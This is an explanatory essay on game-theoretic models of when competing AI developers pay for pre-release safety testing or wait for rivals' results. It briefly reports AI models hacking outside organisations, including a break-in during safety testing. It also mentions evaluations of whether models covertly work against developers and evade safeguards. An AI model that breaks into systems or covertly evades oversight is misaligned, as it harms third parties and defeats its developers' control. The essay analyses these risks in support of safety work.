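# When competing firms should pay for safety testing before release, and whether they wait for each other

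## What is a firm deciding when it times its safety tests?

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built an AI model that writes software. They used similar data and methods, so if one model has a fault, the other is more likely to have it too. Testing whether such a model can break into computer networks costs $10 million and takes six weeks. If A runs the test and publishes the result, B can check only what is specific to its own model, for $4 million. Each firm would rather have the other pay for the full test and publish the result, and each also wants to start selling first.

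Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, can be used to analyze situations like this one, in AI as well as in self-driving cars and other new technologies. Economists call B's saving a spillover (s), the share of one firm's testing cost that a rival saves by seeing the results. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.6 in the example. Each firm decides how much to test, when to test and when to release, and it can release before testing.

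### What the tests consist of

Pre-deployment testing is the costly checking a firm does for dangerous behaviour or defects before it releases a product. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, much of this testing consists of dangerous capability evaluations, in which testers set the model tasks to find out whether it could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats such an evaluation as a set of tests, run by the developer or an outside auditor. Its result is the highest level of danger the model reached in any test. This is a lower bound on how dangerous the model could be, because a model that fails a task today may manage it with better tools or a better prompt, and nobody can score a model on a danger for which no test exists.

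Developers also attack their own models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model (wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it), regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and automated red-teaming, in which software carries out the attacks. Separate tests check alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

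Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Governments also test models, though other governments may object. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until release.

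Economic models reduce all of this to one number, test precision (β), which is the probability that testing detects an unsafe product. If β is 0.7, three in ten unsafe products pass.

### What testing costs

A firm pays for tests in money and computing, in staff and in delay, and these costs are of very different sizes.

Standard tests usually cost little. Running one AI agent (a model set up to take actions such as browsing the web or running code) through eight common benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). But costs vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) leaves out one model's run on a web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost an estimated $20,000, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes long agent tests as increasingly unaffordable for academic groups. A test built for one particular danger can cost much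 more. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that to make a harder version of one cybersecurity test, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Fifty such flaws would come to $5 million at most. That could bankrupt a small evaluator but would be a minor expense for a leading developer. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day.

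Skilled staff are scarcer. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Only part of that work is testing. But most people who can test a frontier model well could otherwise be building the next one, and outside testers need their time too. OpenAI, for example, has promised its evaluators discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the systems under study.

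For a leading developer, the largest cost of testing is probably delay. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model earns most of its money in about six months, and a rival's next release ends that period on a date the firm cannot change, a six-week test uses up nearly a quarter of it. Mathur reports that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. The delay was also for better security and alignment before training rather than for a test before release, though six weeks give competitors the same amount of time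 to catch up in either case.

In the two-firm model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm's only cost of testing is the period of sales it gives up.

### Who gains from a result

A firm that tests its product can better judge whether it is safe enough to release, and can fix or withhold a dangerous product before it causes harm and lawsuits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it regularly makes such judgements about its models, and that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and finances.

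How much a rival gains depends on how alike the products are. Choi and colleagues express this likeness as a risk correlation (ρ), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the safety of one firm's product predicts the safety of the other's. Suppose each firm's model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. With ρ at 0.5, their formulas imply that firm B should raise its estimate for its own model to 60 percent if it learns that A's is unsafe, and lower it to 10 percent if it learns that A's is safe. With ρ at 0, B would learn nothing about its own model from A's. Rivals can also adopt methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can use safety techniques once a developer has published them.

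Something like a spillover may have occurred in the summer of 2026, when firms could well have learned where to look from one another's bad news. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On July 30 Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and disclosures from Meta and Google followed in August and September, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The dates alone do not prove a spillover, and Google disclosed its cases only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

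When a safety test stops a harmful release, most of the benefit goes to the public rather than the firm. That public benefit is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If an unsafe model does $100 million of damage and the courts make the firm pay $30 million, the other $70 million is an externality, and a firm that considers only its profits will ignore it when deciding how much testing to buy.

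A published result is also close to a public good, because firm B can use A's report without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep the report from firms that have not paid. Choi and colleagues instead assume that test results stay private, while everyone sees what happens to a product on the market.

### Three things a firm can wait for

A firm that waits for more safety information could get it from three sources, which create different incentives. Writers often don't say which source they mean.

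A firm may be waiting for a rival's test results. That wait helps only if the rival runs the test and then discloses the findings or lets them leak.

A firm may instead be waiting for a rival's live experience, meaning what people learn about a product's safety only once it is in use. This depends much less on the rival's willingness to publish, since a serious failure among customers is hard to hide. Live experience can also be more informative than any test. Choi and colleagues assume that one period on the market settles whether a product is safe, whereas a test catches an unsafe one only with probability β. The first assumption is generous, since a rare fault may take years to appear. The drawback of relying on live experience is that customers, and perhaps bystanders, may be harmed before a fault is discovered.

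A firm may instead be waiting for more results from its own tests, a reason that doesn't depend on its rivals. Even a firm with no competitors could gain from delaying a decision until it knows more, which is called the option value of waiting. A firm waiting for its own results also pays for all the testing itself.

A firm is free-riding when it waits to benefit from its rivals' tests or their experience with released products without sharing the cost. A firm that instead spends another month on its own tests is producing information that others may later use. The two can look identical from outside, since both have an unreleased product and nothing to announce.

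Choi and colleagues show that competition can produce "insufficient entry", in which fewer firms release early than would maximise the firms' combined profit, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. In their model, a firm that holds its product back can test it in the meantime, so the result shows a shortage of early releases and the live experience they generate, not a shortage of testing.

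### Waiting with the product on sale

How a delay affects other people depends on whether the product is already in use. Suppose again that B's model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe model does $100 million of damage for every month it is on the market. B decides to wait three months for A's test results before running any tests of its own.

If B keeps its model off the market for those three months, it loses sales and customers lose the use of the model, but the model injures no customers. If B sells the model while it waits, the expected damage is $60 million, unless someone traces the harm to the product sooner. An unreleased model earns nothing, so B has a strong reason to finish testing. Once the model is earning money, B's only financial reasons to test are the share of the damage it expects to pay for and the risk to its reputation.

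A firm that sells first may argue that it can withdraw the product if it proves unsafe. In the model by Choi and colleagues, an unsafe product does its harm in the first period, and the firm then takes it off the market. They note that if withdrawal is impossible, the information from an early release loses its value to the firm, which can no longer act on it. This is the case for AI models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

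Instead of withholding a product or selling it to everyone, a firm can stage access, giving some users the system early while still shutting out likely attackers. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this option. Even an unreleased AI model can do harm. Axios reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during safety testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the barrier that matters most, because a capable and misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Holding a product back removes customers' exposure to it, which is nearly all the exposure for most products, but the exposure that remains with frontier AI is large enough to matter.

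### Two opposing pressures

One reason for a firm to hurry is the first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share it gains by moving before a rival. For example, the firm that releases first might keep 60 percent of the customers after an equally good competitor arrives. Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help improve a model, which then attracts more users, and customers find it a nuisance to replace an assistant that has learned their habits. It is less clear how long the lead lasts. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long.

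The opposite pressure is to wait and let a rival bear the cost of finding out. When every firm feels this pressure, the result can be what game theorists call a war of attrition, a stand-off in which each player wants the other to move first.

Game theorists work out where such pressures lead by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. If we ignore the six weeks' delay and assume that knowing whether its own model is safe is worth $8 million to each of firms A and B, whichever firm tests first spends $10 million to gain $8 million. Neither will start, so "nobody tests" is a Nash equilibrium. But if A tested and B followed at the reduced price, together they would spend $14 million and gain $16 million, not counting the benefit to the public.

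## When should a firm without rivals test before it releases?

Without firm B, firm A would still have to choose between selling its model now and testing it first. It could not learn from a rival or lose customers to one, so it would delay only because of its own doubts about the product. Choi and colleagues solve this case before adding a second firm, and their answer is the baseline for judging the effects of competition.

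### Release now or test first

The model has two periods. At the start, the firm believes its product is unsafe with probability λ. It can release the product immediately, delay release by one period to test it, or abandon it and earn nothing.

If the firm releases immediately, it learns from the product's use by the end of the first period whether the product is safe. A safe product earns a profit of 1 each period, and all other amounts in the model are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe product causes a disaster in the period it is released. The firm then pays a liability of L and withdraws the product, which does no further harm.

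If the firm tests first, it earns nothing in the first period. The test flags an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one. The firm shelves the product if it is flagged and otherwise releases it in the second period. The firm weights the second period by δ relative to the first, where δ equals 1 if it cares about both equally.

On average, the two options are worth:

- Release at once: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
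- Test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

A firm that releases at once collects two periods of profit if the product is safe and pays L if it isn't. A firm that tests first collects only the second period's profit, but it pays L only if the product is unsafe and the test misses the fault, which happens with probability λ(1 − β).

Suppose L is 4, δ is 1, β is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. Immediate release is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.20. Testing first is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.46, so the firm should test. By waiting, it gives up 0.70 in expected profit and saves 0.96 in expected liability. The difference, 0.26, is the option value of waiting. The test is valuable only because a bad result would change what the firm does.

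### How much risk justifies a test

The firm's best choice depends on λ. Subtracting the value of testing first from the value of immediate release leaves

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L.

This is the first-period profit that testing would forgo, minus the liability the firm risks by releasing now, plus the liability it would still risk later because the test is imperfect. Immediate release is better when this sum is positive, or when λ is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L). The bracketed term is the share of the liability that testing saves. With the numbers above, that share is 0.8 and the threshold is 1/4.2, or about 0.24.

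Testing first is better than abandoning the product when λ is below 1/(1 + (1 − β)L), which is about 0.56 here. So the firm releases at once if λ is below 0.24, tests if λ is between 0.24 and 0.56, and abandons the product if λ is higher. When λ is 0.56, a clean test result lowers the chance that the product is unsafe from 56 percent to 20 percent. A firm with a liability of 4 and only one period left to sell in breaks even at exactly that risk.

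A firm with only one period and no test would therefore not release a product with λ above 0.20. With two periods, it releases immediately for λ up to 0.24, even though it expects to lose money in the first period when λ is between 0.20 and 0.24. It accepts that loss because releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then keep selling it if it is or withdraw it if it isn't.

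The option to test is worth most for products in the middle of the range. At λ = 0.33, immediate release breaks even, while testing first is worth 0.40. At 0.24 or 0.56, the option is worth nothing because the firm does just as well without testing, by releasing at once or abandoning the product.

If the firm had to pay for the test as well as lose a period of sales, it would still test at λ = 0.3 as long as the test cost less than 0.26, about a quarter of a period's profit. If the test wrongly flagged one safe product in ten as unsafe, the value of testing first would drop only from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis also assumes that a product does no harm while the firm is testing it, which is harder to defend for frontier AI, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

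### When a test is too weak to use

With L at 4 and δ at 1, the formulas give these choices for tests of different precision:

| Test precision (β) | Release at once | Test first | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | λ below 0.21 | λ from 0.21 to 0.83 | λ above 0.83 |
| 0.8 | λ below 0.24 | λ from 0.24 to 0.56 | λ above 0.56 |
| 0.6 | λ below 0.29 | λ from 0.29 to 0.38 | λ above 0.38 |
| 0.4 | λ below 0.33 | never | λ above 0.33 |

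At a precision of 0.4, the firm would not test at any level of risk. Suppose a product is so risky that immediate release just breaks even. Testing first would halve the firm's expected profit, because it would sell for one period instead of two. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if it more than halves the expected liability, so the precision β must be above 0.5. Immediate release does even better for a safer product, and neither option is profitable for a riskier one. For other weights δ on the second period, β must exceed δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.75 when the second period counts three times as much as the first.

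Worse tests make a firm less cautious about moderately risky products. At λ = 0.3, the firm switches from testing to immediate release once β falls below about 0.58. It would abandon a riskier product, with λ = 0.45, once β fell below about 0.69. Axios reported in July 2026 that the capabilities of frontier AI models are becoming harder to measure. If developers' tests detect less, a developer that can withdraw its product has less reason to wait for them.

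### What the firm should have to pay

So far the firm has counted only its own profit and liability. The total effect on society also includes C, the benefit consumers get from a safe product in each period beyond what they pay for it, and D, all the harm an unsafe product does. It excludes the liability L, because L only moves money from the firm to other people.

The formulas for society's best choice are the same as the firm's, except that 1 + C replaces the profit of 1, where C is consumers' gain, and the cost of a disaster, D, replaces the firm's liability, L. The firm's thresholds therefore match society's when L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1) and a disaster costs 8, the right liability is 4.

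Suppose the disaster would cost 20 instead, while L stays at 4. Society would then want the firm to test when λ is between 0.11 and 0.33, and to abandon the product when λ is above 0.33. At λ = 0.2, the firm releases the product untested when it should test it. At λ = 0.45, it tests a product it should abandon, and releases it if the result is clean.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would be a mistake here, because it would receive only half the benefit of a safe product. When D and L are both 8, the firm would abandon any product with λ above 0.38, although society would gain from testing products with λ up to 0.56.

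Liability also can't make a firm run a test whose precision is below the useful minimum, δ/(1 + δ). This minimum doesn't depend on L, D or C, so when a test falls below it, higher liability only leads the firm to abandon more products. Society would not want the firm to run such a test either.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that full liability does work in their model of a single developer. The results are consistent, because their developer charges customers everything the product is worth to them, which amounts to setting C at 0. But they add the condition that the developer and society must agree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages than it really will. In the example with L = 4, suppose regulators put λ at 0.3 and the firm puts it at 0.15. The firm will release at once, and only a liability above about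 7 would persuade it to test. A regulator can't work out that figure without knowing the firm's private estimate of λ.

A firm may also be unable to pay the full damages. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability no longer produces the best outcome when damages cannot exceed a firm's sales revenue. If our firm could pay at most 2, it would release at once for any λ up to 0.38.

### When the firm cannot undo a release

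Much of the case for releasing early depends on the firm's ability to withdraw an unsafe product. If the firm can't withdraw it, an unsafe product released in the first period does damage in both periods.

In the main example, where λ is 0.3, this changes the value of immediate release from a gain of 0.20 to a loss of 1.00. The value of testing first stays at 0.46, because a firm that starts selling in the second period has no later period to withdraw the product. The firm now releases without a test only if λ is below about 0.12, half the earlier threshold.

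Weak tests also become useful when the firm cannot withdraw its product after release. A test with a precision of 0.4 is then worth running for any λ between about 0.15 and 0.29, though it was not worth running when the firm could release the product, watch it and withdraw it. So a developer has reason to run even a mediocre test before publishing a model for anyone to download, but may not if it can switch the model off.

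*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is proportional to the probability that the sector can't switch back. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

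In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The best course is then to spread adoption over about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead justifies quicker adoption.

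The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important one here is that people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Under their formula, the estimated risk falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, even if no sector has adopted the technology.

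### Whether a firm can learn without releasing

Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so society learns nothing by waiting. If adoption is reversible, a planner acting for society should sometimes adopt fully even when it expects more harm than good in the first period. With payoffs that match L = 4 and δ = 1, it should adopt fully up to a risk of one in three. The firm in the model by Choi and colleagues stops releasing at the same risk when its test is too weak to use.

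If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would have adopted the technology anyway should hold some of it back, because good news may come before full adoption, while one who would have refused it may want to adopt a little to learn about it.

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay and Gans often recommends speed, mainly because they disagree about where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave the question to later work. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in use, such as drugs and building materials, but he doubts that they can reveal harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation when AI can write their essays.

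Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cybersecurity rather than with catastrophes. His argument is more convincing for those harms than for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Testers can look for that ability before release, and it would be terrible to discover it through live use. Developers have argued for learning by release more broadly. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks, including those in cybersecurity and biology, is "to ship product and learn".

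Choi and colleagues allow both kinds of learning, but their firm must either keep the product in the lab or sell it to everyone. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer can instead test the product by releasing it to a limited number of users. Testing with more users is more likely to produce a useful result, but it does more harm if the product is dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

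With this kind of test, a developer that expects to lose by releasing to everyone should always try the product on at least a few users, because a small trial teaches it a great deal and can do little damage. This differs from the earlier finding that weak tests are useless, but it holds only because Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed cost of setting up a test. If they included that cost, there would be some products the developer would neither test nor release.

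An unregulated developer also tends to choose too large a trial, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and is optimistic about the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator limit the number of users in the trial and then decide on the wider release.

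## Why would a firm wait for a rival to test first?

Once firm B is back in the market, each firm can again hope that the other will test and publish. Both lose something each month without a result, and whichever firm stops waiting first pays for a test that both can use.

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) treats this as a general problem of how people supply a public good when one of them must pay for it. A village needs only one knight to kill its dragon, so each knight would rather another one went. A safety test fits this description if its result applies to every firm's product and the firm that runs it publishes everything. A test of a component that several developers have built into their models, such as a code library, would come close. A test of a whole model fits less well, because rivals can use only part of the result.

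Firms try to outwait each other only when the test is worth more to each firm than it costs, so each would pay for it if it were sure no other firm would. The $10 million test in the earlier example did not meet this condition.

### How long two identical firms wait

The numbers in this illustrative model don't describe any particular industry. Each of n firms gains V as soon as any of them has the test result. The test costs c, which is less than V, and takes no time to run. The firms share results fully, gain nothing by being first, and discount the future at rate r per year. Here V is $10 million, c is $2 million and r is 0.1, so $10 million a year from now is worth about $9 million today.

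If there are two firms, they can't both plan to test on the same day, because either would do better to wait one more day and let the other pay. Nor can they both plan to wait forever, because either would gain $8 million by testing. So if they behave alike, neither can have a predictable test date. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm tests at a random time, at a constant rate of h per year, or a probability of about h/365 on any given day.

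A will leave the timing to chance only if testing now and waiting a little longer are equally good. Waiting postpones a net gain of V − c, which costs A r(V − c) a year. It also gives the other n − 1 firms time to test, which saves A the cost c at a rate of (n − 1)h a year. The cost and the saving are equal when

h = r(V − c)/((n − 1)c).

With two firms, waiting costs A $0.8 million a year. To offset that cost, B must test at a rate of 0.4 a year, which saves A an average of 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million, a year. A tests at the same rate, so the combined rate is 0.8 a year and the average wait for the first test is 1/0.8, or 1.25 years. The chance that neither firm has tested is 45 percent after one year and 9 percent after three.

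The wait grows quickly with the cost of the test. If the test cost $5 million, half of what the result is worth, the two firms would wait five years on average. If the test still cost $2 million but the result were worth $20 million to each firm, they would wait less than seven months.

### Where the saving goes

Sharing a result saves the two firms $2 million, the price of a second test, but they lose as much to delay when each waits for the other. A is indifferent between waiting and testing at once, so it expects V − c, or $8 million, either way. The two firms together expect $16 million, the same as if each ran its own test on the first day and shared nothing. If they instead appointed A to test at once, A would get $8 million and B $10 million, for a total of $18 million.

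Greater impatience shortens the wait but does not reduce this loss. Suppose the current models go out of date at a random time, six months from now on average, and test results then become useless. The effective discount rate rises from 0.1 to 2.1, and the average wait falls to about three weeks. But there is now an 11 percent chance that the models go out of date before anyone tests, and each firm still expects only $8 million.

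These totals cover only the firms. If a firm sells its untested product while it waits, the expected damage of $20 million a month from the earlier example could add up to $300 million over 15 months.

### More firms to hope for

When there are more firms, each is less willing to test because it has more rivals that might do it. The firms' combined rate of testing also falls.

| Firms | Each firm's testing rate (per year) | Average wait (years) | Total gain ($ million) | Total if one firm tests at once ($ million) |
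|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 40 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 80 | 98 |

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good. *Let George Do It* quotes this claim, and the illustration partly supports it. The average wait never exceeds 2.5 years, however many firms there are, but the total loss keeps growing with the number of firms, because each extra firm could have had the result for free and ends up no better off than if it had paid.

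Olson's claim also holds when firms have no chance to wait. *Let George Do It* describes the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann in which all players decide once, at the same moment, whether to pay. With the same V and c, each of two firms would test with 80 percent probability. Both would test 64 percent of the time, and neither would 4 percent of the time. With ten firms, the chance that nobody tests rises to 17 percent. Each firm again expects exactly $8 million, so the loss is the same size as when firms can wait, but it comes from duplicated or missing tests instead of late ones.

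### One firm can simply go first

Identical firms can behave differently. If B will never test, A does best to test at once and get $8 million. If A will test at once, B does best to do nothing and get $10 million. These choices form an equilibrium with no delay, as do the same choices with the roles reversed.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, work out every Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. In a range of these equilibria, one firm tests at once with some probability and, if it doesn't, both go on to test at random times as before. For example, if A tests at once with probability one half, A still expects $8 million and B expects $9 million. Only one of the firms can do this, because if A might be about to test, B does better to wait a moment and see.

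By their result, the two firms' total in the illustration is between $16 million and $18 million in every equilibrium, and the symmetric equilibrium is the worst. Long delay is therefore likely only if the firms cannot settle which goes first. They may well fail to, because the firm that never tests ends up $2 million better off. Each firm therefore has a reason to look as if it will never test, perhaps by not hiring any testers.

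### When one firm has more to gain

When testing costs one firm more than the other, the equilibrium with random timing tends to have the higher-cost firm test first. Suppose the test would cost A $2 million and B $4 million. The pair would do best if A tested, but in this equilibrium each firm must test often enough to keep the other willing to wait. Because A loses more from delay and saves less by avoiding the test, B has to test at a rate of 0.4 a year and A at only 0.15. The average wait rises to 1.8 years, and B goes first 73 percent of the time.

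Differences in size have the same odd effect. If both firms' costs are $2 million but the result is worth $40 million to A and $10 million to B, then B, the smaller firm, goes first 83 percent of the time. Firms seem unlikely to behave like this, and the equilibrium is also fragile. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, argue that the drawn-out contest disappears when conditions fluctuate randomly during the stand-off and the players' payoffs from giving in differ.

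Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, reach a more plausible answer by assuming that the benefits end at a known date. Suppose the test result is worth $1 million a year to each firm for ten years. At a discount rate of 0.1, A would no longer pay $2 million for the test once fewer than about 2.2 years remain, and B would no longer pay $4 million once fewer than about 5.1 years remain.

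After year 4.9, B will never test, so A would have to test immediately or go without testing. Shortly before year 4.9, B could still gain by testing, but it would gain more by waiting a little for A to test. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to wait then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the first day, when A tests and B does nothing.

In general, the firm that would stay willing to test until the latest date is the one that tests, and it does so immediately. Other things being equal, this is the firm that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, has the longest time to use the result, or is the most impatient. Firm A may think B's testers are less capable than its own, but Bilodeau and Slivinski show that preferences about who does the testing don't change who goes first, as long as each firm would still rather get the other's test for free than pay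 for its own.

This argument would work even if A's cost were only a dollar lower than B's, which is a reason to be wary of it. It also requires both firms to know both costs and the end date exactly, and each to trust the other to reason backwards over several years.

The prediction that a large firm will test at once is much more reliable when its rivals are too small to pay for the test themselves. Suppose the test costs $2 million, and the result is worth $40 million to A and $1.5 million to B. B will never pay for the test. A knows this, so it tests immediately in every equilibrium, and B benefits from the result without paying.

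### When firms don't know each other's costs

A firm can rarely see what a test would cost its rival, since much of the cost is staff time and lost sales. Bliss and Nalebuff analysed this case and found an equilibrium in which a firm with a higher cost waits longer, so the firm with the lowest cost eventually tests for everyone.

*Preemption Contests Between Groups* (Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, 2019) gives a more general formula that can be used to calculate the waits. Suppose A and B each know their own cost, but know only that the other's is between $1 million and $3 million, with every value equally likely. The result is still worth $10 million to each. A firm with a cost of $1 million tests at once. A firm waits five months if its cost is $1.5 million, 1.3 years if it is $2 million, and 3.3 years if it is $2.5 million.

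Each firm here has a definite date for testing, which its rival cannot predict. The average wait for the first test is about one year. If the range of possible costs shrinks towards $2 million, the average wait approaches 1.25 years, as in the original illustration. The random timing in that illustration therefore need not mean that firms decide by lottery, because small private differences in cost would have the same effect.

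The number of firms matters less when costs are private. With more rivals, a firm with a given cost waits longer, but the chance that at least one firm has a low cost also rises. Barbieri and colleagues show that either effect can be stronger. In this example, the average wait rises to 1.24 years with five firms, then falls to 1.21 years with ten. Ten firms with identical costs of $2 million would wait 2.25 years, so the long delays in large groups depend heavily on the firms having the same costs.

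*Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that, even with private information, there is generally a continuum of equilibria in which firms with the same costs behave differently. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) obtains a single equilibrium by allowing for the possibility that a player never gives in. It also finds that, with more than two players, the set of players actively taking part can change over time. An industry of ten firms might therefore contain only a few that could plausibly test next.

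The industry would wait longer if several firms had to run separate tests before any of them could benefit. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) studies a similar case, in which firms keep losing money until enough of them have given in. In that case, how long each firm waits doesn't depend on how many must give in. So an industry that needed three tests would wait until the third firm gave in and tested, and the first two would gain nothing in the meantime.

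### What a deadline does

Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, adds a deadline to a contest between two players. If neither has volunteered by then, one of them, chosen with equal probability, has to do the job. Delay costs each player a fixed amount per unit of time, assumed here to be $1 million a year, with V at $10 million and c at $2 million as before.

If the deadline is six months away, both firms wait for the draw, which gives each an even chance of paying $2 million. The delay costs each firm another $0.5 million, so each expects $8.5 million. If the deadline is three years away, either firm may test at any time in the first two years, and there is a 14 percent chance that neither does. Neither will test in the third year, because by then each prefers to wait for the draw. Each firm expects only $8 million, the same as without a deadline. The deadline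 helps the firms only if it is less than a year away.

A deadline can also discourage waiting if the opportunity disappears once it passes. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of an oil company that loses its lease if it hasn't drilled by a certain date. In their model, such a deadline leaves only equilibria in which one firm moves immediately. But this result depends on firms being able to act at any instant. If they can act only at fixed intervals, such as at monthly board meetings, an equilibrium with waiting can survive.

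Morath's main finding is that a firm may prefer not to know what a test would cost it. Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million, and the draw is nine months away. B finds out its own cost, and A sees this but doesn't find out its own. If B's cost is low, B tests at once because it knows that A will wait for the draw. A's expected payoff is about $9.1 million, and B's is about $8.4 million. If A had also found out its cost, its expected payoff would be only about $8.6 million. So when the deadline is short, a firm can gain by letting its rival see that it hasn't studied how it would run a test.

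### When firms can see only what others do

In all of these contests, every firm learns the full answer from a single test. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) instead studies investors who see only one another's actions. An investor's profit doesn't depend on what the others do. But investors act only if they have private reasons for optimism, so each investment is good news for the others.

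Product releases can work the same way. Suppose A's and B's products are either both safe or both unsafe, with even odds. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and releases its product only if the result is good. A release earns $4 million if the products are safe and loses $6 million if they aren't, so a firm with a good result expects to gain $1 million by releasing at once. If A waits and sees B release, A can infer that B's result was good too. If A's own result was also good, A then puts the chance of safety at 84 percent instead of 70 and expects to gain $2.4 million from releasing.

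If B were sure to release after a good result, A would do better to wait and see whether B released. But if both waited, neither would learn anything. Suppose waiting one period reduces the value of profits by 10 percent. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm with a good result then releases at once 78 percent of the time. If neither does, each takes this as bad news about the other's test, and neither ever releases. When the products are safe, there is a 20 percent chance that neither reaches the market, compared with 9 percent if both firms acted on their own results.

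A firm with a good result still expects only $1 million, the same as if it couldn't see its rival. Chamley and Gale find that, in general, strategic delay cancels everything the players could have gained from watching each other. The players in this game can also stop acting before anyone has learned enough, whereas in the test-sharing contest some firm eventually runs the test and everyone gets the answer.

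Waiting is most likely when players can respond to each other quickly, because the delay is then short. Chamley and Gale show that investment can collapse almost immediately under these conditions, but not when players must wait longer between decisions. Beyond some point, adding players only increases the number who delay. In very large groups, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. If the players are also patient, they almost never invest in a bad project, but they may abandon a good one.

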